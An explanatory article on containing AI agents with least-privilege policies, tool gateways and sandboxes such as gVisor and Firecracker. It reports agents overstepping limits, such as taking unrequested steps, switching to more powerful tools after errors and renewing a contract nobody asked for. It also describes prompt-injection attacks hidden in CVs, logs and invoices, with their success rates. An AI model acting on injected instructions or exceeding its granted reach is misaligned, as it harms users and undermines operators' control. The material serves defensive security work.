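# Isolating AI agents: designing and checking limits on what they can reach across containers, clusters and accelerators

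## What isolation means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software tools carry it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Isolation means setting up the agent's environment so that it can reach only the files, networks, credentials, machines and processors its task needs, whatever action the model chooses. Operators of time-sharing computers in the 1960s and 1970s had to keep one customer's programs away from another's data, and much of the isolation engineers now use for agents descends from that work.

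An agent's *reach* is everything it can read, change, run or contact. A *boundary* is a point where software or hardware outside the agent decides whether an action goes through. An assistant that fixes a bug in one software project needs the project's files and a way to run the tests. It does not need the developer's email, the company's cloud passwords or the customer database, but all of these may be within its reach if it runs under the developer's own account.

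### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts his definition and follows the loop through a single request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

A program called the runtime waits for an event, such as a user message or a scheduled trigger. It then collects the chat history, any notes saved from earlier sessions (the user's location, say) and descriptions of the available tools, here a weather service and a spreadsheet editor. It assembles these into the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's input, and adds the user's request. If the model's output contains a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends the result to the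 list of messages. The model then generates its next output from the longer list. In the weather example, the model first calls the weather service and then, with the forecast in its input, calls the spreadsheet editor to write the file. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

The model only produces text. Ordinary software acts on that text, for example by opening a file, so an engineer can place a boundary between the text and the action.

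An engineer can't do the same job by reading the code in advance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares an agent with a controller, a conventional program that manages other programs. A reviewer can learn what a controller will do by reading its code, but an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and everything that enters its input during the task. Each tool result can change the next choice of tool, and if an agent keeps a memory between sessions, one bad document can influence it for weeks. Pirch and colleagues find similar unpredictability in "skills", the packages of written guidance that users install to extend an agent. The same skill can lead to different tool calls with a different model, task or surrounding text, so someone who approves a skill has not approved a particular set of actions.

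Attackers can change what an agent does by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. This fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody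 will ever fully fix prompt injection.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes Claude taking steps nobody had asked for in order to finish a task. It also says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal.

### The machinery underneath

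The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, and it controls access to files, memory, the network and devices. Other programs cannot use these directly. To open a file, for example, a program makes a *system call*, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses. The processor enforces this arrangement. In the basic design described in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a single bit in the processor records whether the kernel, which they called the supervisor, is in control. While the bit is off, a hardware register confines the running program to its own region of memory. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only through an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the kernel, at an entry point the kernel's designers chose.

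A *container* is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. It shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel puts every container on the machine at risk. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a *microVM* is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Engineers use all of these to build *sandboxes*, environments with their own boundaries for running untrusted code. A *cluster* is many machines that operators manage as one pool, usually with the open-source software Kubernetes. A *pod* is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs and consists of one or more containers placed together. An *accelerator* is a processor for AI computation, such as a GPU or TPU.

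In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for their equivalents in current agents, including the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Only 11 had a true equivalent, and 65, most of them protections, were missing altogether. The researchers attribute the gap to agent builders having treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating-system designers assume that any running program may be hostile. The count covers only mechanisms inside the agent, so a sandbox around the whole agent would not change it. If anything, the result strengthens the case for an outer boundary, since so little inside the agent would stop a bad action.

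### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the first clear statement of the problem. He imagined a customer who must give private data to a service program that somebody else wrote. Even if the system stops the service from opening anything the customer has not granted, the service can still leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. He called this impractical because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. Under the transitivity rule he proposed instead, if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too.

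Most agents are not totally isolated, because they have to contact a model that often runs on another company's servers. Transitivity is a more useful rule but a demanding one, since an agent with no internet connection is not confined if one of its tools has one. Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. An agent with long-term memory breaks that condition by design. Podala Narasimha advises giving each session a fresh sandbox and discarding it afterwards, which partly restores the condition.

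Lampson identified three routes by which a program can leak information: storage, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and *covert channels*, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on system load. He believed designers could block covert channels, but possibly at high cost, and suggested that a customer might accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead. Engineers who isolate agents face the same choice between blocking these channels and limiting how fast they leak.

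Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* holds that every program should run with the fewest privileges it needs to do its job, which limits the damage from accidents and attacks. Podala Narasimha applies this to agents by setting privileges for each class of task rather than for the whole product, so an assistant allowed to restart a server for one class of task doesn't automatically have that permission for another. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. Agents often don't meet this requirement. Li and colleagues tested three coding assistants and found access checks inside individual tools, but no single check around the whole process.

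Two more of the eight principles in the 1975 paper bear on agents. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to deny any access that had not been explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permitted actions shows up quickly because something fails to work, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions can go unnoticed for years. A list of forbidden actions suits agents especially badly because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, and large language models are very poorly suited to such inspection.

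Least privilege does not settle whose privileges a program is using. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing records were lost. The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to indicate which one it was exercising.

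Like the compiler, an agent holds its own credentials and acts for others, but far more parties can direct it, including its user and strangers whose text it reads. Hardy's fix was the *capability*, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it, so that the user's request can carry only the user's authority. David C doubts that any fix will make a language model safe in this role and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model has direct access to every tool it can call. He also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An agent that reads email from the public would then have only the powers its owner would give to the public.

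### Whether the model can count as a boundary

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, write rules into their system prompts, and add classifiers, which are smaller models that screen inputs and actions. Podala Narasimha argues that none of these measures is a security boundary, because they make misbehaviour less likely without ruling it out. A designer should assume that an attacker already controls every choice the agent makes, and ask what its environment would still prevent. Li and colleagues reach a similar view using Anderson's test for security mechanisms, which requires that nobody can bypass the mechanism or tamper with it, and that someone can verify it. Rules in a prompt meet none of these requirements. The model that is supposed to apply the rules also reads the hostile text, and, as Pirch and colleagues note, later text can override the rules.

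One counterargument is that the probabilities are now very low. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A classifier in Claude Code catches roughly 83% of the agent's overeager actions before they run and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. Citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are large gains, and such defences may be the only protection where no outside boundary is available.

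Attack success rates are still averages over particular tests, and an attacker picks the setting and can try again. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported widely varying results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a system that operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better, though *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, a company whose agents read a thousand hostile documents a day should expect about one successful attack a day.

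Harmful instructions sometimes contain nothing that would alert the model. During an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from its legitimate user and read like routine work. Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor would have done the same, and that only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped the attack.

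Human approval has a similar weakness, because people pay less attention to each permission request as the number of requests grows. Users of Claude Code accepted about 93% of them. A firm boundary, such as a sandbox, can make an agent more convenient as well as safer. When Anthropic put a sandbox around Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because most actions inside the sandbox no longer needed a person's consent.

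Anthropic's engineers now design the environment first and steer the model second. They reason that training shapes what an agent tends to do, while the environment determines what it can do. That seems right. Nobody in this debate proposes giving up training or classifiers, but people still disagree about how much reach a low failure rate can justify. The safer course is to set an agent's reach as if the model had no defences, and to treat the lower rate of bad actions as extra protection.

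### What isolation cannot do

Lampson noticed that a confined program might still do its job badly, and he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. Isolating an agent leaves the same problem. As Podala Narasimha puts it, policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise". An agent permitted to restart a service may do so at the worst moment, and one permitted to propose code changes may propose a subtly harmful one, leaving a human reviewer to catch it. Lampson took some comfort that bad work leaves evidence in the customer's hands, but that evidence helps less when the agent writes more code in a day than its reviewers can read.

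Data can also leave through routes the designer opened on purpose. An agent that uses an outside company's model sends that company everything in the model's input. Two of the incidents Anthropic considers most instructive involved data leaving through a permitted path, and its engineers now think of approving a destination as allowing everything an agent could do there.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Corporate security teams complained to Anthropic that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Anthropic's desktop agent. The company responded with logs that administrators collect afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

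Every boundary depends on a *trusted computing base*, which is all the components that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. Sandbox software and each program that enforces a policy add to that base. Anthropic's engineers found that the widely used components in their products held up well and that the failures were in the parts they had written themselves.

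## Deciding what the agent may reach

Before engineers build a boundary, someone has to decide what the agent needs inside it. In an example from Podala Narasimha, a high error rate in a company's checkout service triggers an alert. The service runs in `prod-payments`, one of the *namespaces*, or named divisions, of the company's Kubernetes cluster. An agent has to read the recent logs and metrics, work out what is wrong and, if a restart might help, propose one. It does not need to delete anything, read another team's logs or browse the web.

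An engineer can use a description like this to list the files, system calls, network destinations, credentials, cluster objects, accelerators and other agents that the agent may reach, along with how long it may run and how much it may spend. Anything not on the list is forbidden, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### From a task to a list

An engineer who starts from existing credentials usually grants far more access than the agent needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. If the user connects it with a classic access token that covers repositories, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and the tools work in every repository the user can access.

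Beyond the choice of tools, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for limits on when the agent may use a tool, which arguments it may pass, how much data comes back and what authority a sub-agent inherits. Arguments matter a great deal on a cluster. For example, a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running can help handle extra traffic, but setting the number to zero shuts the service down.

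Even a sensible limit on arguments can allow actions that aren't part of the task. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI suggests looking for the *maximum completed effect*, the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This is a good test for each line of the list.

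Many companies give an agent every permission that goes with an employee's role. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated the resulting exposure using tasks from a fictional company with 15 permissions weighted by risk. Compared with granting all 15, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had set a limit in advance of fewer than 10% of tasks, which no version of the model met.

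A predicted list is therefore better as a first draft than as a final decision. *ClawGuard* (2026) includes a template for such a draft, in which a model writes network, file and command rules using only the system prompt and the user's request, and queues doubtful commands for the user to decide on. However, Noyan warns that the permission model will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task description.

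The finished list can be a file that software enforces. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, reads a file that lists the directories the agent may read or write, the user account it runs under and its network rules. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, operators can change the network rules while the sandbox is running, but the directory and account settings are fixed when it is created.

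### What the list has to withstand

Podala Narasimha's threat model has five sources of trouble, which can combine. The first is an attacker who controls something the agent reads, such as a log line or a support ticket. The second is an attacker who runs or takes over a server that provides the agent's tools, and who can change the tools' descriptions or replies at any time. Either can lead to the third, which is harmful code that the agent itself writes and runs. The fourth is an insider with few privileges who asks the agent to do what they could not do themselves. The fifth is a model that makes a mistake or gets stuck in a loop without any attacker involved. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because nobody has to cause them, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

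Good evidence shows that agents overreach even without an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases. Simulated connection errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 cases, but switched to one in 13 cases after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two.

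Infrastructure work, the category closest to the checkout task, had some of the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 7.1%, and newer models may do better. But an agent called in to fix a failing service will keep running into errors, and these models sought more power when they hit errors, so the agent should not decide what it may reach.

Podala Narasimha sorts the possible harms into ten classes. The table's last column matches each class with the part of the list that limits the damage most.

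| Threat class | Example on a cluster | Relevant part of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A hidden instruction in a log line tells the agent to reconfigure a service | Tools and cluster objects |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to scale a production service to zero | Tool arguments |
| Confused deputy | The agent uses its own broad authority in place of the requester's | Credentials |
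| Tampering with tools | An approved tool server changes what its tools do | Approved tools and their versions |
| Untrusted code | A generated script attacks the kernel or looks for credentials | Files and system calls |
| Data theft | The agent sends secrets or logs to an attacker | Network destinations |
| Poisoned memory | Hostile text enters long-term memory and affects later sessions | Files and stored memory |
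| Runaway action | The agent restarts a service again and again | Time and money |
| Impersonation between agents | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one | Other agents |
| Untraceable action | Nobody can connect an action to a request or an approval | None (this needs good logs) |

OpenAI's guide has eight classes that largely overlap with these. It adds tampering with safeguards and audit records, which is a reason to keep the list out of the agent's reach. Both documents draw on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent.

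Podala Narasimha assumes for all ten classes that the attacker controls the agent, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which instructions a model will obey. This assumption covers only the agent and the material it handles. The design still trusts the cluster's control software, the machine's kernel, the identity provider and the *tool gateway*, a service between the agent and its tools that checks each call.

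A risk estimate can change greatly if it assumes that the attacker fully controls the model. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on seL4, a small kernel that researchers have mathematically verified in certain configurations. Hidden instructions succeeded in 48% of cases when an agent held every available function, and in 7% when it held only the functions its task needed. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. With the same limited functions, about 27% of attacks succeeded, so an engineer relying on the 7% figure would have underestimated the remaining exposure almost fourfold.

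Every successful attack against the limited agent used functions that the task required. In the first test, about half of the successful attacks used a payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. Only a limit on the function's arguments, such as a list of approved recipients, could have stopped these payments. The lists of allowed functions came from the benchmark's own solutions, so they were tighter than an engineer could expect to write without knowing the exact task in advance.

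### Untrusted input, sensitive access and outside effects

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

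Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a broader design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could meet the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without private data, or having a person check each message before it goes out.

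Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition of state changes but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any two of the properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without sensitive access should be able to change only systems that don't matter, such as a test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection if engineers count every system worth protecting as sensitive.

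Paying suppliers is a good test of the rule because it needs all three properties: reading invoices from outsiders, comparing them with private records and sending money. Alhindi split the job among five agents so that each one, considered alone, kept the rule. The agent that read suppliers' emails, for instance, had no access to the bank. But the agents passed text to one another, and once Alhindi traced where that text could go, four of the five broke the rule.

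Alhindi sent the team an email with a hidden note asking for a change to a supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator made the change in 7 of those 23. No money went to the attacker in those runs, but the next payment to that supplier would have used the new details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted four fields from each invoice and discarded the rest. In 40 further runs, the note reached no agent and no bank details changed. Alhindi got the right answer from the rule after applying it to the team as a whole.

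That solution works only when the task needs a few predictable facts from the untrusted material. Parkinson and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent that has read public issues must move private code into a public repository. They would require either the owner to approve that use or a trusted process to clean the material before a separate session publishes it. Starting a new session is not enough if that session acquires the same three properties. Approval is the weaker option because people pay less attention when requests are frequent, so these exceptions need to be rare.

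Parkinson and colleagues are also stricter than Meta about changes during a session. They count a property as held until the session ends, even if the agent loses the permission behind it, because whatever the agent read is still in its context. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then read private data, as long as it loses the ability to communicate externally before the switch. Meta's version allows more useful work, but it depends on closing every outgoing route in time.

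### How much the agent may do alone

Whether an agent should act without asking also depends on whether it is working in staging, a rehearsal environment, or production, the live system. Podala Narasimha divides an agent's tools into four tiers. *Observe* tools read. *Propose* tools prepare a change for a person to review, often as a *pull request*, a suggested edit to the files that define the system. *Act* tools change a running system directly, and *destructive* tools delete things.

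| Tool tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the change |
| Act | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive | Approval | Approval | Deny |

The agent can propose changes in any environment, but in production a proposal has no effect until a person merges it. The agent can also make direct changes in development and staging, though those in staging trigger a notification. In production, the tool gateway holds each direct change until a person approves that exact call. A person can approve a deletion in development or staging. In production, the Kubernetes API server, which handles requests to change the cluster, rejects deletions even if a person has approved them, so the agent has to propose them in a pull request.

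Podala Narasimha's sample gateway policy doesn't quite match this table. It allows restarts and scaling, with approval, only in namespaces whose names begin with `prod-`, and refuses them everywhere else by default. A team that copied it unchanged would give its agent less freedom in development than in production. The mistake is a safe one, but it shows why a team should compare its written list with the policy its software enforces.

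The table also treats all reading alike, although production logs may contain customers' details. OpenAI points out that a disclosure cannot always be undone. Letting the agent read automatically is reasonable only after the list has narrowed what it can read.

### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four weaknesses that the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, found repeatedly over six months of assessments. The most common was a lack of control over who could use the agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials but would respond to any authorised user of the internal network. The other three were tools that let the agent run arbitrary code, missing limits on *egress* (network traffic leaving the agent's environment), and passwords or keys in plain text where the agent could read them.

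NVIDIA describes its sample only as "multiple AI agents", ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. Most were connected to chat. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents there were, how many the team exploited or how often each failure occurred, so a company can't use the findings to estimate how likely its own agents are to have these problems. One of the remedies NVIDIA recommends is its own OpenShell.

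The findings are still useful for checking a list. Three of the failures concern entries already on it, but the most common one calls for adding the people and systems allowed to give the agent instructions. The red team found that agents were significantly harder to test when they ignored unauthorised users, and that egress limits slowed its work.

### The checkout agent's permitted reach

In Podala Narasimha's design, two agents share the checkout task. A *reader* has read-only tools and looks at the raw logs and metrics. A *planner* receives the reader's summary and decides what to propose. Their permitted reach, gathered from the paper's description and sample policies, looks like this:

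| Entry | What the agents may reach |
|---|---|
| Source of instructions | The alert, which carries its own service identity |
| Files | No directories on the host machine; a temporary workspace of 512 MiB (about half a gigabyte) in a separate sandbox if a script is necessary |
| System calls | In the sandbox, those that the container software's default filter allows |
| Network destinations | Name lookup, the tool gateway and one model service; none outside the cluster for the sandbox |
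| Credentials | For each agent, an identity whose cloud permissions cover only calls to the model; no stored passwords or keys |
| Cluster objects | Logs and metrics in `prod-payments`; a restart of the service with approval; no deletion or scaling to zero |
| Proposed changes | Pull requests in approved repositories |
| Accelerators | None |
| Other agents | Each other |
| Time | One approval covers one exact call and then expires; no overall limit given |
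| Money | Budgets for model use and spending; no amounts given |

The entry for accelerators is an inference. Podala Narasimha doesn't discuss them, but the model runs behind a remote service, so neither agent needs an accelerator. The service's owner would have to supply the missing figures for time and money, and could also remove the sandbox for this task, since nothing in the example requires the agents to run a script.

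The reader has two of the three properties in the Rule of Two. It takes untrusted input, because an attacker might have written some of the log lines, and it has access to private data, but it can't change anything. The planner can request a restart but never sees the raw logs. However, the reader sends the planner a summary, so by Alhindi's test the pair has all three properties, just as the invoice team did. The design satisfies Meta's rule for the restart only because an on-call engineer has to approve it. That engineer needs to see the exact call and the evidence behind it, because the planner's explanation may be based on text an attacker wrote.

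## Choosing the boundary around a running agent

Something has to enforce the list of what the agent may reach while its code runs. In the checkout example, Podala Narasimha reserves a separate sandbox for any script the agent writes. Suppose the agent writes a short Python script that opens `errors.csv`, an extract from the logs, and counts the failures in each hour. Nobody has reviewed the script, and a malicious line in the logs may have influenced it.

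An engineer can run the script in a container, where it is a restricted process on the machine's kernel. gVisor instead puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the script and the machine's kernel. Firecracker and Kata Containers run the script in a virtual machine. The script's request to read `errors.csv` takes a different path in each case.

### How Linux restricts a process

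Container software combines several features of the Linux kernel. *Namespaces* control what a process can see. (Kubernetes namespaces, which divide a cluster, are unrelated.) One kind gives the process its own file tree, another hides the machine's other processes, and another gives it its own network interfaces, or none. Inside a user namespace, a process can appear to be root, the administrator account, while having only an ordinary user's privileges on the rest of the machine.

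*Control groups*, or cgroups, limit how much of the machine's resources a container can use. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* (Sekaran and Selajev, 2026) explains that namespaces provide a container's view of the machine and cgroups meter its processor time, memory and disk traffic. If the script gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own allowance.

Linux also divides root's power into about 40 *capabilities*, such as permission to change network settings or to load code into the kernel. These are different from the tokens Hardy proposed, which are also called capabilities. A script that counts errors needs no Linux capabilities, so the container software can remove them all before the script starts.

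A *seccomp* filter then limits which system calls the process may make. The kernel runs the filter on every call, and the filter can allow the call, refuse it, kill the process or refer the decision to a supervising program. The filter can read the call's number and simple arguments, but not a file name, because the call contains only the memory address where the name is stored. A seccomp filter can therefore block a script from opening all files, but it can't allow `errors.csv` while blocking another file in the same directory.

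Linux leaves that finer decision to *security modules*. With AppArmor, an administrator writes each program a profile listing the paths it may use. With SELinux, the administrator labels processes and files and writes rules about which labels may interact. Landlock is newer and needs no administrator, so any program can use it to give up access to files or network ports, for itself and for every program it starts. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes nono, an open-source agent sandbox that uses Landlock to set limits lasting for the life of the process.

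*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a research sandbox for agents that applies these restrictions in a fixed order. The parent program first creates a child process. The child applies its Landlock rules, installs a seccomp filter and waits for the parent to attach a supervisor before loading the untrusted program. The kernel enforces every rule that the engineer could write in advance, and the supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later, rather than running with weaker protection on an older kernel.

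Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, including reading a forbidden file and connecting to an unlisted host, and Sandlock behaved as its policy required in all of them. The restrictions added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Startup time matters for coding agents because they may run dozens of short commands a minute.

### Why a shared kernel remains the weak point

In an ordinary container, the script calls the machine's own kernel to open `errors.csv`. The kernel looks up the name in the container's file tree, applies the security module's rules, reads the disk and copies the data back to the script. It also enforces every restriction on the script.

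Those restrictions reduce the amount of kernel code the script can reach, but a flaw in the remaining code can still expose the whole machine. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, a filter protects well only if it fits the program closely. A filter loose enough for most programs has to expose most of the kernel.

System-call limits are hard to fit to agents. An engineer can watch a web server for a week and list the calls it uses, but a coding agent may run a compiler in the morning and a database in the afternoon, and the engineer can't know in advance which calls the next program will need. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

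### One file read through gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, gives each sandbox its own kernel, called the Sentry. The Sentry is a new implementation of Linux's system calls, written in the programming language Go. To the script it behaves like a kernel, but to the machine's real kernel it is another ordinary program.

When the script tries to open `errors.csv`, gVisor intercepts the request before the host kernel acts on it. By default, it uses seccomp to catch the call and pass it to the Sentry. The Sentry looks up the name in its own record of the sandbox's files. In gVisor's basic design, the Sentry can't open files on the host, so it sends the request to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more access. The Gofer opens the file if the operator has made it available to the sandbox. The Sentry then reads the contents and copies them into the script's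 memory.

gVisor (2023) described these exchanges with the Gofer as a large source of overhead and introduced a mode called directfs that avoids many of them. Some requests never leave the Sentry. For example, if the script requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table.

The Sentry never passes the script's system calls straight through to the host, though it makes some host calls of its own. It runs under namespaces, cgroups and a seccomp filter, which add a second layer of defence. The same filter can be used for every workload because it only has to fit the Sentry. An attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel, which shares no code with it. However, a program can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

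### The same read through Firecracker and Kata

A virtual machine needs a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that creates the machine and imitates its disk, network card and other devices. Firecracker is a small monitor that Amazon built to run customers' short programs in its cloud. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's support for virtual machines.

Inside a Firecracker microVM, the script sends its request to the microVM's own full Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which looks for `errors.csv` on a virtual disk. If the data isn't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel places a request in a queue it shares with Firecracker. This request identifies blocks of the disk but doesn't include the file's name. Browserbase, which sells browsers for agents to use, explains that the guest is designed to work with Firecracker's virtual disk, so Firecracker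 doesn't have to imitate old hardware in detail. Firecracker reads the matching data from an ordinary file on the host, puts it in the guest's memory and signals that it is ready. The guest kernel then gives the data to the script.

Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside microVMs, using Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or another monitor underneath. On Kubernetes, a pod's containers share one microVM. Kata can give the guest a virtual disk, in which case a file read works as it does in Firecracker. It can also share a directory from the host. The guest kernel then sends a request for the file, rather than for disk blocks, to a helper program on the host, which opens the file.

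Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how each design uses the host kernel. They ran a light task, printing a line of text, and a heavier one, loading two large Python libraries. They counted the different system calls that reached the host and looked up how many the seccomp filter would have allowed. The third product in the table uses runc, the standard program for starting containers.

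| Design | Different host calls, light task | Different host calls, heavy task | Calls the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| Container (runc) | 57 | 62 | No filter found |

Firecracker used the same 13 calls for both tasks because the guest kernel handled the extra work. These counts roughly indicate how much of the host kernel is exposed, but not how many flaws that code contains. Container software usually comes with a seccomp filter, and the checkout design depends on one. The container product in this test had an empty filter, so a team should check that filtering is on.

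### Start time, memory and slowdown

Figures for these systems are scattered and often old. The best-known come from *Firecracker* (2020), the paper that introduced Amazon's monitor of the same name, which reported a boot time of about 100 milliseconds and 3 MB of extra memory for each microVM. The older monitor QEMU needed 131 MB. Disk access was Firecracker's weak point, with a limit of about 13,000 small reads a second according to Justin Lin's notes on the paper. The notes also record network traffic of about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. The short boot time and low memory use help explain why microVMs became practical, but the figures are too old to plan a system around in 2026.

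*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes an agent system built on Firecracker, reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Browserbase reports about 125 milliseconds, and the hosting company Northflank reports less than 100 for Cloud Hypervisor, the monitor it uses under Kata. Both companies' figures come from undated guides, and Northflank's covers only booting the virtual machine, after which Kata still has to start the container.

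| Sandbox | Start-up | Memory or slowdown | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | No measurable slowdown of the Redis database | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Docker container | About 44 times as long as Sandlock | Redis ran at about 76% of normal speed | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Firecracker | Low hundreds of ms | Not given | *Tracekit Box*, October 2026 |
| Firecracker | About 125 ms | Under 5 MiB per microVM; 2–8% slower | Browserbase, undated |
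| Firecracker (history) | 100 ms, or 150 ms including the request to start it | 3 MB per microVM | *Firecracker*, 2020 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Under 100 ms | Not given as a number | Northflank, undated |
| Cloud Hypervisor (history) | Not given | 13 MB per microVM | *Firecracker*, 2020 |

Wang and Zheng also list a startup time of about 200 milliseconds for gVisor, but they measured only Sandlock and Docker. Their Docker result works out to roughly a quarter of a second on a modest laptop processor, which is no faster than the recent Firecracker figures. The common belief that containers start much sooner than microVMs may therefore be out of date. However, these figures come from different machines and cover different steps, so a team choosing between gVisor and Kata would have to time both on its own work.

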